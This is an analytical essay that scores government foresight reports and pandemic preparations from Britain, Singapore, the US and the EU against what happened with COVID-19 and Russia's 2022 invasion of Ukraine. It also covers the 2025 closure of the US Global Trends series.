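The 2008 report was too pessimistic about vaccines. It assumed that no effective vaccine would exist, though it added in a footnote that researchers might achieve a breakthrough against influenza within several years. This was a sensible view at the time, since the quickest vaccine yet developed, against mumps, had taken about four years. But COVID-19 vaccines arrived quickly enough to change the course of the pandemic, and a planner who had considered that possibility would have ordered syringes and decided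 early who should be vaccinated first.

The 2012 scenario mentions misinformation, but the governments in it worry about panic. In 2020 and 2021 the greater trouble came from people who believed that the virus was harmless, that phone masts spread it or that the vaccines were dangerous. In 2017 the council described information "echo chambers" that were eroding any shared understanding of world events, but it did not connect them with disease. Health officials cannot control an outbreak if much of the public disbelieves them.

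### The council's own verdict

The National Intelligence Council's next edition came out in March 2021, when the official death toll had passed 2.5 million. The council had insisted for years that it did not predict the future, but in a separate essay, *The COVID-19 Factor*, it claimed some credit for a forecast. It wrote that earlier editions had "forecasted the potential for new diseases" and even imagined scenarios with a pandemic, but admitted that "we lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth of its disruptive potential".

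The essay lists what the council had not foreseen. Low earners lost the most, and women left work to care for relatives. Families without a good internet connection fell behind. Programmes against malaria, measles and polio lost money and staff. In countries that were already polarised, people argued over the response and looked for someone to blame. Private companies and foundations were crucial to vaccine research.

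The admission is fair, but the council had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. In 2008 it had pictured far more deaths, and in 2012 a more severe global breakdown. Its mistake was to assume that deaths would cause the disruption. COVID-19 killed fewer than 1 percent of the people it infected, yet schools closed, airports emptied and the world fell into recession because governments and ordinary people changed their behaviour to avoid the disease. An official who had prepared for the council's pandemic would have had plans for mass burial and guarded borders, but perhaps none for paying the wages of people whose workplaces had closed.

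The academics who reviewed the series before the 2012 edition had also warned the council about this kind of gap. They asked for more work on second- and third-order consequences, meaning the effects of the effects, and suggested simulation exercises. In 2021 the council wrote that the pandemic's "unanticipated second- and third-order effects" had reminded it how uncertain the future is.

### The best hit, or a safe bet?

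The case for calling this the series' best forecast rests on its detail. An official who read the 2008 box carefully would have known not to rely on travel bans, to expect people without symptoms to spread the disease, and to prepare for a second wave. The council wrote nothing as practical about September 11, the financial crisis or the Arab uprisings. In 2012 it also put the warning where a minister would see it, and got the speed and severity about right. It named a SARS-like virus as a possible cause when most pandemic planning was about influenza.

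However, at the base rate, each edition's period had about an even chance of including at least one pandemic. The 2008 claim came true within seven months, when the WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu that had begun in North America. That pandemic killed a few hundred thousand people in its first year and fits the description on the council's page poorly. A warning in print since 2004 was bound to look prescient eventually, and many others were giving it too. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that the world was not ready for a fast-moving pandemic.

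The council's declining attention to pandemics also counts against it. If it was convinced in 2012 that a pandemic was among the most disruptive events possible, it is odd that the pandemic in its 2017 edition was the last of nine items in a piece of fiction. The 2017 edition was the current one when the virus appeared, and it contained the least about pandemics.

But the bet was riskier than the base rate for pandemics of any kind suggests. The board has since called COVID-19 the deadliest respiratory pandemic since 1918, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). If pandemics that severe come about once a century, the chance of one between 2012 and 2030 was about 16 percent. The once-a-century rate rests on a single case and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, the council deserves credit for specifying a severe pandemic.

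It isn't known whether any of these passages led to action. President George W. Bush ordered a national pandemic plan in 2005 and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to pay for it. But according to his homeland security adviser, he was alarmed by a history of the 1918 influenza that he had read that summer, not by the council's report of the previous December.

### The score

Only the 2012 edition meets all three conditions for a hit. The 2008 edition has the better description, but it overestimated deaths by a factor of more than ten and gave the subject little prominence.

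| Report | Score on COVID-19 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2000 | Not scored | Its period ended in 2015 |
| National Intelligence Council, 2004 | Partial hit | Foresaw the halt to travel, but took false comfort from SARS and left disease out of its summary |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Partial hit, strong | Very close on type, region and spread; far too many deaths, and one box among 28 |
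| National Intelligence Council, 2012 | Hit | Right on type, speed and rough severity, in the executive summary |
| ESPAS, 2015 | Partial hit, weak, on its summary | Named a pandemic as one of four dangers, without describing it |
| National Intelligence Council, 2017 | Partial hit, weak, on its main text | One line in a scenario, with a lucky date |

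## COVID-19: what Britain and Singapore did with the warnings

No known plan or budget resulted from what the American reports said about pandemics. Britain and Singapore are better places to study the effect of warnings, because both had scanning programmes and pandemic plans, and both later published long reviews of their own performance.

### Two entries in the British register

The British government's Foresight programme published *Infectious Diseases: Preparing for the Future* in 2006, after consulting more than 300 specialists about the next ten to 25 years. The specialists listed eight kinds of disease that would matter, including newly emerged pathogens, infections that pass from animals to people, and acute respiratory infections. COVID-19 probably belongs to all three. They also proposed research on hand-held tests for use at home and on ways to screen large numbers of travellers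 at airports, neither of which Britain had in the spring of 2020. The study counts as a partial hit because it named the right kinds of disease but did not describe any of them reaching the scale of COVID-19.

Emergency planners worked from the classified assessment behind the public risk register. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, they ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing Britain, with a separate entry for other emerging infections. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, gives the number of deaths planners assumed each would cause.

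| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 the official British death toll from COVID-19 had passed 225,000.

### How officials built the worst case

The sums behind the figure of 820,000 are in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), an assessment that officials wrote in 2019 and the Inquiry later released. They took the 1918 influenza, which killed 2 to 3 percent of those who fell ill, as a guide to how bad a pandemic could plausibly be. Then they worked through the population:

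1. Britain had 65.6 million people in 2016.
2. Half of them fall ill, which is 32.8 million.
3. Of those, 30 percent need a medical assessment (9.84 million) and 4 percent need a hospital bed (1.31 million).
4. A quarter of the hospital patients need the highest level of critical care (328,000).
5. Of everyone who falls ill, 2.5 percent die, which is 820,000.

The cases arrive in up to three waves of about 15 weeks each, and up to a fifth of workers are absent at the peak.

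The department left out the effects of any government response because it could not know how well a measure would work against a virus that did not yet exist. It did estimate that there would be 328,000 deaths if antiviral drugs cut the share of patients who died to 1 percent, and 3.28 million if the virus killed 10 percent. For a moderate pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, the department gave 65,600 deaths, but its own assumptions (21.3 million people ill, 0.2 percent of them dying) come to about 43,000.

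The department put the likelihood of the worst case at 1 to 2 percent a year, because one of the four influenza pandemics of the previous hundred years had been that deadly. Officials were less careful when they briefed Matt Hancock, the new health secretary, in 2018. They listed a 3 percent yearly chance of a pandemic next to a worst case of 750,000 deaths, but the 3 percent was the frequency of pandemics of any kind, and only one in the twentieth century had been nearly that severe.

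Officials used SARS as their model for new infections other than influenza. In the Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2024), an assessment from 2016, they imagined infected travellers coming home and infecting their families and hospital staff before the disease died out. They had "low confidence" in this, but high confidence in the companion entry, the Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023). They thought sustained spread in Britain unlikely, partly because they believed British hospitals controlled infection better than those in South Korea, where Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus, had spread in 2015. But in the next paragraph they wrote that a respiratory pathogen "could spread widely".

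The Department of Health also included a more severe alternative, the Black Death, which it thought had killed about 60 percent of Europe's population. It described nothing between 1,000 deaths and the Black Death, and COVID-19's severity was between the two.

COVID-19 killed roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the people it infected. If half of the British population had caught it, the department's method would give about 220,000 to 390,000 deaths, so the influenza entry was two to four times too high. The entry for new infections described the right family of viruses, but its figure of 200 deaths was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The register was partly right. It gave a pandemic more weight than any other emergency, and its influenza entry had the right order of magnitude, but it would have misled an official preparing for a new coronavirus.

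### The exercises of 2016

Officials rehearsed both kinds of outbreak in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people to stop its real outbreak the year before, and the participants wanted to know how that had worked. They agreed on 12 actions, but the department failed to assign them to anyone. Its top official, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that staff had partly completed some of them. Local councils did not learn of the exercise until autumn 2022.

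In Exercise Cygnus, a much bigger exercise held over three days in October, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, prisons and local emergency groups acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 more deaths than normal. They concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One detailed lesson was that social care would need far more support if hospitals moved patients there to free beds, as planned. In the spring of 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a COVID-19 test.

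| Exercise | What officials meant to do | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Write a briefing on the South Korean outbreak | Not done |
| Alice | Compare quarantine with self-isolation at home | Not done |
| Cygnus | Draft an emergency law for a pandemic | Done |
| Cygnus | Plan for very large numbers of deaths | Partly done |
| Cygnus | Plan extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Unfinished |
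| Cygnus | Revise the national pandemic strategy of 2011 | Unfinished |

The draft law was useful, because it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. In February 2017 the cabinet committee on emergencies had also agreed to study the more important question of whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, along with more radical ways of slowing transmission and plans for several kinds of pandemic. The next month officials set up a board to follow up Cygnus, but they left all three out of its work plan.

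The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By then the work was far behind schedule, partly because staff who should have been preparing for a pandemic were planning in 2019 for a no-deal exit from the EU. Ministers had refused to let departments plan for a Leave vote before the 2016 referendum.

### "The wrong pandemic"

Hallett, a retired judge, took evidence from 68 witnesses and published her findings on 18 July 2024. She wrote that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She rejected the claim by some witnesses and departments that COVID-19 was a black swan, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Jimmy Whitworth, one of her expert witnesses, said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

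Officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan and received only interim documents that two health agencies had written for their own purposes. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Hancock told her that the choice of virus was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with mass deaths instead of preventing them. Under the 2011 strategy, still in force in 2020, the government would have tried to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks while encouraging healthy people to carry on with their normal lives. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer, "half" agreed with Hancock. He accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but said they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

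The two mistakes are connected. Influenza symptoms usually appear within one to three days of infection, so contact tracers have little time to find the people a patient has infected, and planners had reason to doubt that the disease could be contained. COVID-19 symptoms typically take about five days to appear, which gives tracers more time, and tracing and quarantine had stopped SARS. Planners who thought only about influenza had little reason to build a large tracing service, and the department had shelved its work on quarantine to save staff time.

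Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the risk assessments, defended the method. She said that no government can plan for everything, that officials would adapt what they had, and that writing several scenarios for each risk would have needed more staff than she had. Whitworth and another expert, Charlotte Hammer, thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen on this scale, and Hallett agreed.

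But Hallett's criticism doesn't depend on knowing which virus would come, because laboratories that can expand quickly, trained tracers and stocks of protective clothing are useful against many diseases. Sir Mark Walport, who was chief scientific adviser in 2013, told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". He had written to the prime minister that year that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only unevenly for preventing them.

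Hallett made ten recommendations. She wants officials to assess several scenarios for each risk, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish its findings within three months and let outsiders challenge official advice. She also wants an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for emergencies. The governments had replied by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. The UK government accepted most of the recommendations at least in part, and in the autumn of 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal. The exercise simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus, which belongs to a different family from influenza and the coronaviruses. The register's main pandemic entry now covers an unknown pathogen.

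Parliament and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry are still working on the subject. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published its report *Are we ready?* (2026) on 16 November, and the Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) three days later.

### What Singapore built after SARS

SARS infected 238 people in Singapore in 2003 and killed 33, and much of the spread happened in hospitals. According to the timeline by the School of International Futures, scenario planning had not prepared the government for the outbreak, and in 2004 it set up the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in the secretariat that coordinates national security.

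Analysts use the programme's shared software to look for unusual patterns. When they find one, they discuss what it might mean and pass the more serious possibilities to senior officials. The Centre for Strategic Futures grew out of this work. It looks further ahead, coordinates foresight across government and keeps a set of methods that any ministry can use. In 2010 the government also put a foresight unit in the finance ministry so that foresight would affect budgets. Skill in foresight helps civil servants win promotion.

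It is hard to tell whether any of this helped in 2020. The *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (Prime Minister's Office, Singapore, 2023) recounts that the health ministry noticed press reports of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The ministry alerted emergency departments and began checking the temperatures of travellers from Wuhan. Health officials elsewhere read the same reports that week, so Singapore's scanning gave it no head start. It is not known whether the classified system contributed.

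The measures that clearly helped Singapore came from the experience of SARS itself. The government built a 330-bed National Centre for Infectious Diseases, which opened in September 2019. England's specialist centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total, for a population ten times as large. Singapore had also introduced a colour-coded alert scale, signed up hundreds of private clinics to treat patients in an outbreak, and stockpiled masks and protective clothing. In February 2020 it gave every household four masks from its reserves.

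Singapore's government raised the alert level on 21 January 2020 and set up a task force of ministers the next day. Doctors confirmed the first case on 23 January. Tracers then followed up the contacts of known patients and kept the outbreak small for about two months. The country recorded its first two deaths on 21 March.

### The dormitories

In Singapore, about 320,000 migrant workers, most of them from South Asia and China, lived in dormitories where a dozen or more men often shared a room. Health officials found several infected construction workers in February 2020, and the first dormitory cluster in late March. On 5 April the government closed off two dormitories. Within three days the virus had reached at least nine more. On 7 April the government began the "circuit breaker", an eight-week national lockdown.

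By December tests had shown that 47 percent of dormitory residents had caught the virus. Few died, because most residents were young and healthy. In its own review, published in March 2023, the Singapore Prime Minister's Office wrote that without decisive action the outbreak could have caused "mass casualties" in the dormitories and spread to the rest of the population.

SARS had spread mainly in hospitals, and after 2003 Singapore's government prepared its hospitals very well. It paid much less attention to crowded housing, although planners could have identified migrant workers' dormitories as a danger in any outbreak of respiratory disease. Britain had likewise prepared for the kinds of pandemic it had already experienced.

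In its review of the pandemic, Singapore's government listed eight things it had done well and six it could have done better, Khalik (2023) reported in the *Straits Times* article *Singapore flags errors, good calls and lessons*. It accepted that its early advice against wearing masks had been too definite. The review is more candid than many governments would be, but the government was still judging itself. The review draws on interviews conducted by Peter Ho, the former head of the civil service who had done most to create the scanning programme. Hallett's inquiry in Britain, by contrast, could compel ministers to give evidence under oath.

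Critics in Singapore have focused on how long the restrictions lasted. Leon Perera, then an opposition member of parliament, pointed out in *On the Covid White Paper* that migrant workers lived under movement limits until 1 March 2023. By his account, they had a higher vaccination rate than other residents, who had long been moving freely.

### Comparing the deaths

Countries count COVID-19 deaths differently, so the fairest comparison uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. In *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, Ong (2023) reported that Singapore had 1,711 deaths from COVID-19 to the end of 2022 and about 2,000 further excess deaths, a total of more than 3,700, or about 650 per million people. The WHO estimates that Britain had roughly 150,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, or about 2,200 per million.

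Much of that gap comes from differences unrelated to foresight. Nearly one in five people in Britain was 65 or older, against about one in nine in Singapore, including migrant workers. Old people were by far the most likely to die, so adjusting roughly for age would reduce the ratio from more than three to one to about two to one. Singapore is also a single city with one main airport and two road links to Malaysia, and one government controls its borders, its hospitals and much of its housing.

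The first year gives stronger evidence that preparation helped. By the end of 2020 Singapore had recorded 29 deaths and Britain more than 70,000, a difference far too large for the two populations' ages to explain. Singapore then vaccinated more than four fifths of its people before it let the virus spread widely.

Comparison with other places suggests that learning from SARS gave governments time, but that later decisions determined how they used it. Taiwan and South Korea, which had dealt with SARS and MERS respectively, could expand their testing within weeks. New Zealand had almost no experience of either disease but also had very few deaths, because it is remote and closed its borders early. Hong Kong had suffered far more from SARS than Singapore and kept COVID-19 deaths low for two years. Then the Omicron variant arrived in early 2022, when many of its oldest residents had refused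 vaccination, and more than 9,000 people died in about three months.

### Why the 2019 index misled

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a Washington non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a research arm of the *Economist* group published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Singapore came 24th, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. In 2020 Singapore, New Zealand and Vietnam had hardly any deaths from COVID-19, while the United States and Britain had some of the highest totals in the world.

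The index relied on published documents, so a government could score well for having a plan even if the plan would not work. Britain had a strategy, a stockpile, a risk register and a programme of exercises. The documents could not show that officials had assigned nobody to act on the lessons of Exercise Alice, or that the strategy assumed the virus could not be stopped. The index also could not measure how quickly a president or prime minister would act. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a large research group, reported in the *Lancet* that preparedness scores did not explain differences in infection rates, but that places where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

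Countries that score highly on the index tend to be rich, with older populations and more accurate death counts, which makes their pandemic results look worse than they were. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for age and undercounting in 2023 and found that countries with higher scores generally had lower excess mortality. Some of the team had worked on the index, but the correction is reasonable. The score therefore helps distinguish a country with working laboratories from one without. It was little help in ranking Britain against Singapore, and the report on Exercise Cygnus would have been more useful to the British government.

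### The Monitoring Board, 2019 and 2026

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, the WHO and World Bank panel, gave a more accurate picture of the world's readiness a month before the index appeared. Its report, *A World at Risk*, described a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. COVID-19 has killed roughly 22 million by the estimate Hallett uses, and the world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020. The warning counts as a hit because the Board named the right kind of disease, was within a factor of four on deaths and devoted its whole report to the danger. The Board had asked governments to show progress by September 2020, but the first cases appeared three months after the report, so hardly anyone could have acted on it in time.

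In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concluded that "the world is not safer from pandemics" in its news release *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). The Board reviewed the international health emergencies of the past decade and found that new investment had not kept up with the growing risk. COVID-19 vaccines had taken 17 months to reach poor countries, and vaccines against mpox, a viral disease that spread widely in Africa, had taken almost two years to reach the low-income countries it affected. Development aid had fallen to levels last seen in 2009. The Board also judged that disputes over Ebola and COVID-19 had damaged trust in governments, which would make people less likely to cooperate next time.

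The Board asked governments to provide long-term funding for preparedness and for the first days of an outbreak, and to finish a WHO pandemic agreement that would give poor countries fairer access to vaccines. It also asked for a permanent independent body to monitor pandemic risk, because its own mandate ends in 2026.

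## Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the foresight offices after it, 2021 to 2026

On 24 February 2022 Russian troops entered Ukraine from Russia, Belarus and Crimea, in the largest attack by one European state on another since the Second World War. The troops advancing on Kyiv, the capital, failed to take it and withdrew by early April, but fighting continued in the south and east, and millions of Ukrainians fled abroad. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and then backed separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, in a war that had already killed about 14,000 people. Russia's hostility to Ukraine was obvious after 2014, but foresight offices could still add a warning that Russia might try to conquer the whole country.

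### What the long-range reports said

A box in the National Intelligence Council's 2012 edition of *Global Trends* described three possible futures for Russia. Russia could become a partner of the West, stay ambivalent, or become "a very troublesome country", using its military advantage to intimidate and dominate its neighbours. The council thought the last was most likely if a Russian leader faced anger over falling living standards and wanted to rally nationalists.

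That fits the seizure of Crimea, which came 14 months later. Vladimir Putin's approval rating had fallen after street protests in 2011 and 2012, and it rose above 80 percent after he took the peninsula. It fits the 2022 invasion less well. Russia's economy had recovered from the pandemic, and in July 2021 Putin had published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Ukraine's move towards the West seems to have mattered more to him than discontent at home.

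*Russia 2030* (2012), a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, summed up the box's three futures as "pretty good Russia, not as good Russia, and bad Russia", and said the world had already seen all three. The criticism is fair, because the council gave no odds and the three futures cover most of what a country can do. Russia had invaded one neighbour, Georgia, in the 21 years since the Soviet Union broke up. At that rate, the chance of at least one more such invasion by 2030 was about 58 percent, although a rate based on a single case is very rough.

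The council also expected Europeans to go on believing that their main security problems, such as cyber attacks, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and refugees from unstable regions, came from globalisation. Many European governments did think that way until 2022, so the council predicted their opinions correctly, but it did not say that those opinions might be mistaken.

The 2017 edition covers Ukraine in the most detail. In an annex on the next five years, the National Intelligence Council called Russia's foreign policy a source of "considerable volatility" and wrote that Russia would almost certainly keep seeking "territorial buffer zones on its borders". It expected Russia to keep destabilising any Ukrainian government that tried to join the EU or NATO. For other countries in the region, it listed Russia's possible methods, from money for friendly governments "through to military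 intervention". It thought Russia was unlikely to regain political dominance in Kyiv, and Russia did not.

But the summary gave a different impression. In it, the council wrote that Chinese and Russian aggression would "stay below the threshold of hot war", though with a serious risk of miscalculation. It also thought economic trouble and a wish to avoid overextension might eventually restrain Putin. The forecast covered the five years to January 2022, a few weeks before the invasion.

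The National Intelligence Council published its next edition, *Global Trends 2040*, in March 2021, while Russia was moving troops towards Ukraine in an earlier build-up. *Global Trends 2040* describes Russia as a declining but disruptive power whose army, weapons of mass destruction and willingness to use force would let it play "spoiler and power broker in the post-Soviet space". The council wrote that Russia wanted a protectorate over much of Eurasia. In one scenario, set well after 2022, a Russian government after Putin tries to distract people from problems at home by threatening to intervene on behalf of ethnic Russians in neighbouring countries outside NATO, but the scenario does not include an intervention.

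In this edition the council dropped the five-year political forecasts for each region. The regional pages now held projections of population, income, religion and climate, and listed Kyiv among the five largest cities of its region in 2035, with 3 million people. The council said it had left out near-term crises to concentrate on longer trends. That was reasonable for a twenty-year report, but it left the new administration without the kind of forecast that had dealt most directly with Ukraine in the 2017 edition.

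The council did better at anticipating how such a war would be fought. It expected more wars between states, and thought personalist regimes, where one person holds power, were the most likely to start them. It wrote that advanced weapons might matter less in a long war between major powers, as armies lost expensive equipment and used up munitions. It also thought precise weapons could make combat deadlier without making it more decisive. By the summer of 2022, both armies in Ukraine were fighting mainly with artillery, and the West was struggling to make enough shells.

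ESPAS published its outlook to 2030 in April 2019. Its lead author was Florence Gaub, then deputy director of the EU Institute for Security Studies. The chapter on long-term trends, which the European Commission put online as *Welcome to 2030*, calls conflict "a likely feature of the decade", but its discussion of Russia is mainly about American opinion. ESPAS argued that the United States would stay committed to NATO only while it saw Russia as a threat, and that this perception was "dwindling" because Russia seemed to be in decline. It noted that Europeans did not all agree, and concluded that Europe had to be able to defend itself. After 2022, that advice looked better than the reasoning behind it. ESPAS also projected that the population of the EU's eastern neighbours would fall by 3 million, from 74 million to 71 million, by 2030. The war drove about 6 million people out of Ukraine alone.

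In its March 2021 review of foreign and defence policy, the British government called Russia the most acute direct threat to Britain's security. The same month, it announced a smaller army and cut its planned tank fleet from 227 to 148.

### The warnings of late 2021

In 2017 the council's chairman wrote that secret intelligence was "not of much help in peering out beyond a year or two", but it can be decisive over a few months. In October 2021 American intelligence officers told President Joe Biden that Putin was preparing a large invasion, and Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow at the start of November to warn against it. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in Brussels that month.

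On 3 December the *Washington Post* published an outline of Russia's plan from an American intelligence document. Russia could attack early in 2022 with about 100 battalion-sized units and 175,000 troops. It then had roughly 70,000 near the border. By 18 February the American estimate was between 169,000 and 190,000.

The two governments then released details almost weekly. On 22 January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it believed Russia was considering as a puppet leader. In early February American officials said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On 17 February the British defence ministry published a map of possible invasion routes, including one from Belarus to Kyiv. The next day Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack and that Kyiv was a target.

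This early warning was unusually good because it included the attacker, the target, the routes, the size of the force and the approximate date. But the Americans were wrong about what would follow. General Mark Milley, their most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The West had prepared for a quick Ukrainian defeat followed by a guerrilla war, so the first weapons it sent were mostly portable missiles. Ukraine did not get large numbers of Western artillery pieces until April.

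### Why several governments did not believe it

Poland and the Baltic states, which had warned about Russia for years, mostly took the intelligence seriously. France and Germany did not expect a full invasion. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when it began, and his staff had to get him out by road. General Thierry Burkhard, France's military chief, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right. French analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options.

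The French correctly expected an invasion to bring Russia enormous losses, and fewer than 200,000 troops were too few to occupy a country of about 40 million people. But the French wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Intelligence officers call this error mirror-imaging, or expecting an opponent to reason as you would. The Americans had evidence of what Putin intended, so they did not need to judge whether his plan was sensible.

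European officials also had reasons to doubt the American warnings. In 2003 the United States and Britain had justified the invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. In August 2021 the Afghan government had collapsed far faster than the United States expected. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. The Americans often shared their conclusions without the sources behind them. In late January 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western leaders to stop spreading panic because it was hurting the economy, which made it hard for the German government to be more alarmed than his.

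*Foresight Myths, Debunked*, from the Berlin think tank GPPi, puts more of the blame on habits of mind. It argues that Angela Merkel, chancellor until December 2021, and her coalition partners never questioned their assumptions about Putin, even when new information contradicted them. It adds that groups settle on comfortable views because people avoid conflict with close colleagues and allies. These explanations fit Germany's long reliance on trade with Russia, but they could be made to fit almost any surprise. They also explain less about France, whose analysts seem to have considered an invasion carefully and reached the wrong conclusion.

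GPPi also cites research on warnings of war by Christoph Meyer and colleagues at King's College London, who found that warnings work better when decision-makers trust the people giving them and hear specific options for preventing the danger. In late 2021 there was little trust and there were few options. Nobody proposed sending troops to Ukraine, and the main threat against Russia, sanctions, would hurt Germany more than the United States.

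Some governments did act. Britain began flying about 2,000 anti-tank missiles to Ukraine on 17 January 2022, and American and European officials drafted sanctions in advance, which is partly why they could freeze much of Russia's central bank reserves within days. Ukraine moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes. These steps did not stop the invasion, but they probably helped Ukraine survive the first week.

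### The energy shock

In 2021 the EU bought about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia. During 2022 Russia cut most of its pipeline deliveries, and the European wholesale gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to a peak of more than €300 in August 2022. Inflation in the euro area reached 10.6 percent that October. A mild winter, lower gas use and liquefied gas imports, many of them American, prevented serious shortages.

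A dispute between Russia and Ukraine had already cut off gas to parts of south-eastern Europe for nearly two weeks in January 2009. Yet in 2021 the National Intelligence Council treated Europe's dependence on Russian gas as a weakness for Russia, writing that the Kremlin would lose revenue if Europe bought less. That was correct over several years, but in the first winter Russia could do without European customers more easily than Europe could do without the gas.

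ESPAS came closer. Its 2015 list of dangers included an energy crisis, though the only war on it was in the Asia-Pacific. In 2019 it rejected the idea that countries that trade with each other do not fight, and pointed out that sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. That advice would have been useful to the European governments that had presented gas pipelines as a source of peace.

There was an early warning of this shock too. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, let its storage sites in Germany run very low in autumn 2021. In January 2022 Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, accused Russia of holding back supplies amid tension over Ukraine.

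### The score

| Source | Score on the invasion | Why |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2012 | Partial hit, weak | Named Russian domination of neighbours by force as one of three futures, without odds |
| ESPAS, 2015 | Miss, on its summary | Expected a war in Asia; a weak partial hit on the energy crisis |
| National Intelligence Council, 2017 | Partial hit | Right about Russia's aims in Ukraine, but expected aggression short of open war |
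| ESPAS, 2019 | Miss, on its chapter on trends | Expected conflict somewhere, and wrote about Russia mainly as a fading worry for Americans |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Miss, on its passages about Russia | Described a spoiler in decline; its scenario stops at threats |
| American and British early warnings, 2021–22 | Hit | Right on attacker, target, size and date; wrong about how long Ukraine would hold out |

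The 2017 edition deserves less credit than its wording suggests, because Russian troops were already in Ukraine when the council wrote it. A generous marker could raise the 2021 edition's rating to a weak partial hit because of its scenario.

### The end of Global Trends

The Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series, continued for three and a half years after the invasion began. When Tulsi Gabbard closed it in August 2025, ODNI wrote that the group had neglected its purpose and that the "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to push political aims that conflicted with all of Trump's national security priorities. ODNI did not publish the draft or quote from it, so outsiders cannot check the charge.

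The second half of that charge is odd, because the standards for American intelligence analysis require it to be independent of political considerations. A report does not break them by disagreeing with a president. Saving money seems to have mattered little, since ODNI listed expected savings of $7 million to $40 million a year for each of four other units it was cutting back but gave no figure for this one. In the same reorganisation, it told its research agency to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts".

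Former officials told the *New York Times* that the real obstacle was climate change, because the subject got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series ever had a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "offensive and wrong". He was hardly neutral, since the group wrote the draft under Biden. But the 2021 edition made the environment one of four forces shaping the world, and it came out two months after Donald Trump's first term ended. The group must have done much of that work under Trump, which makes it harder to explain its interest in climate as loyalty to Biden.

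A government may reasonably argue about which subjects such a report emphasises, since that is a matter of judgement. But withholding the whole report is closer to the British ban on planning for a Leave vote, and the next group of analysts will know from it which subject is unwelcome.

No official successor to the 2021 edition is known. In May 2026 ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page still listed that edition as the newest, and the council's old page for the 2012 edition had moved to an archive that ODNI no longer updates. The staff worked on the 2017 edition for two years, travelled to more than 35 countries and gathered ideas from over 2,500 people. At that pace, a new team would have to start early in 2027 to have an edition ready for the next president in January 2029.

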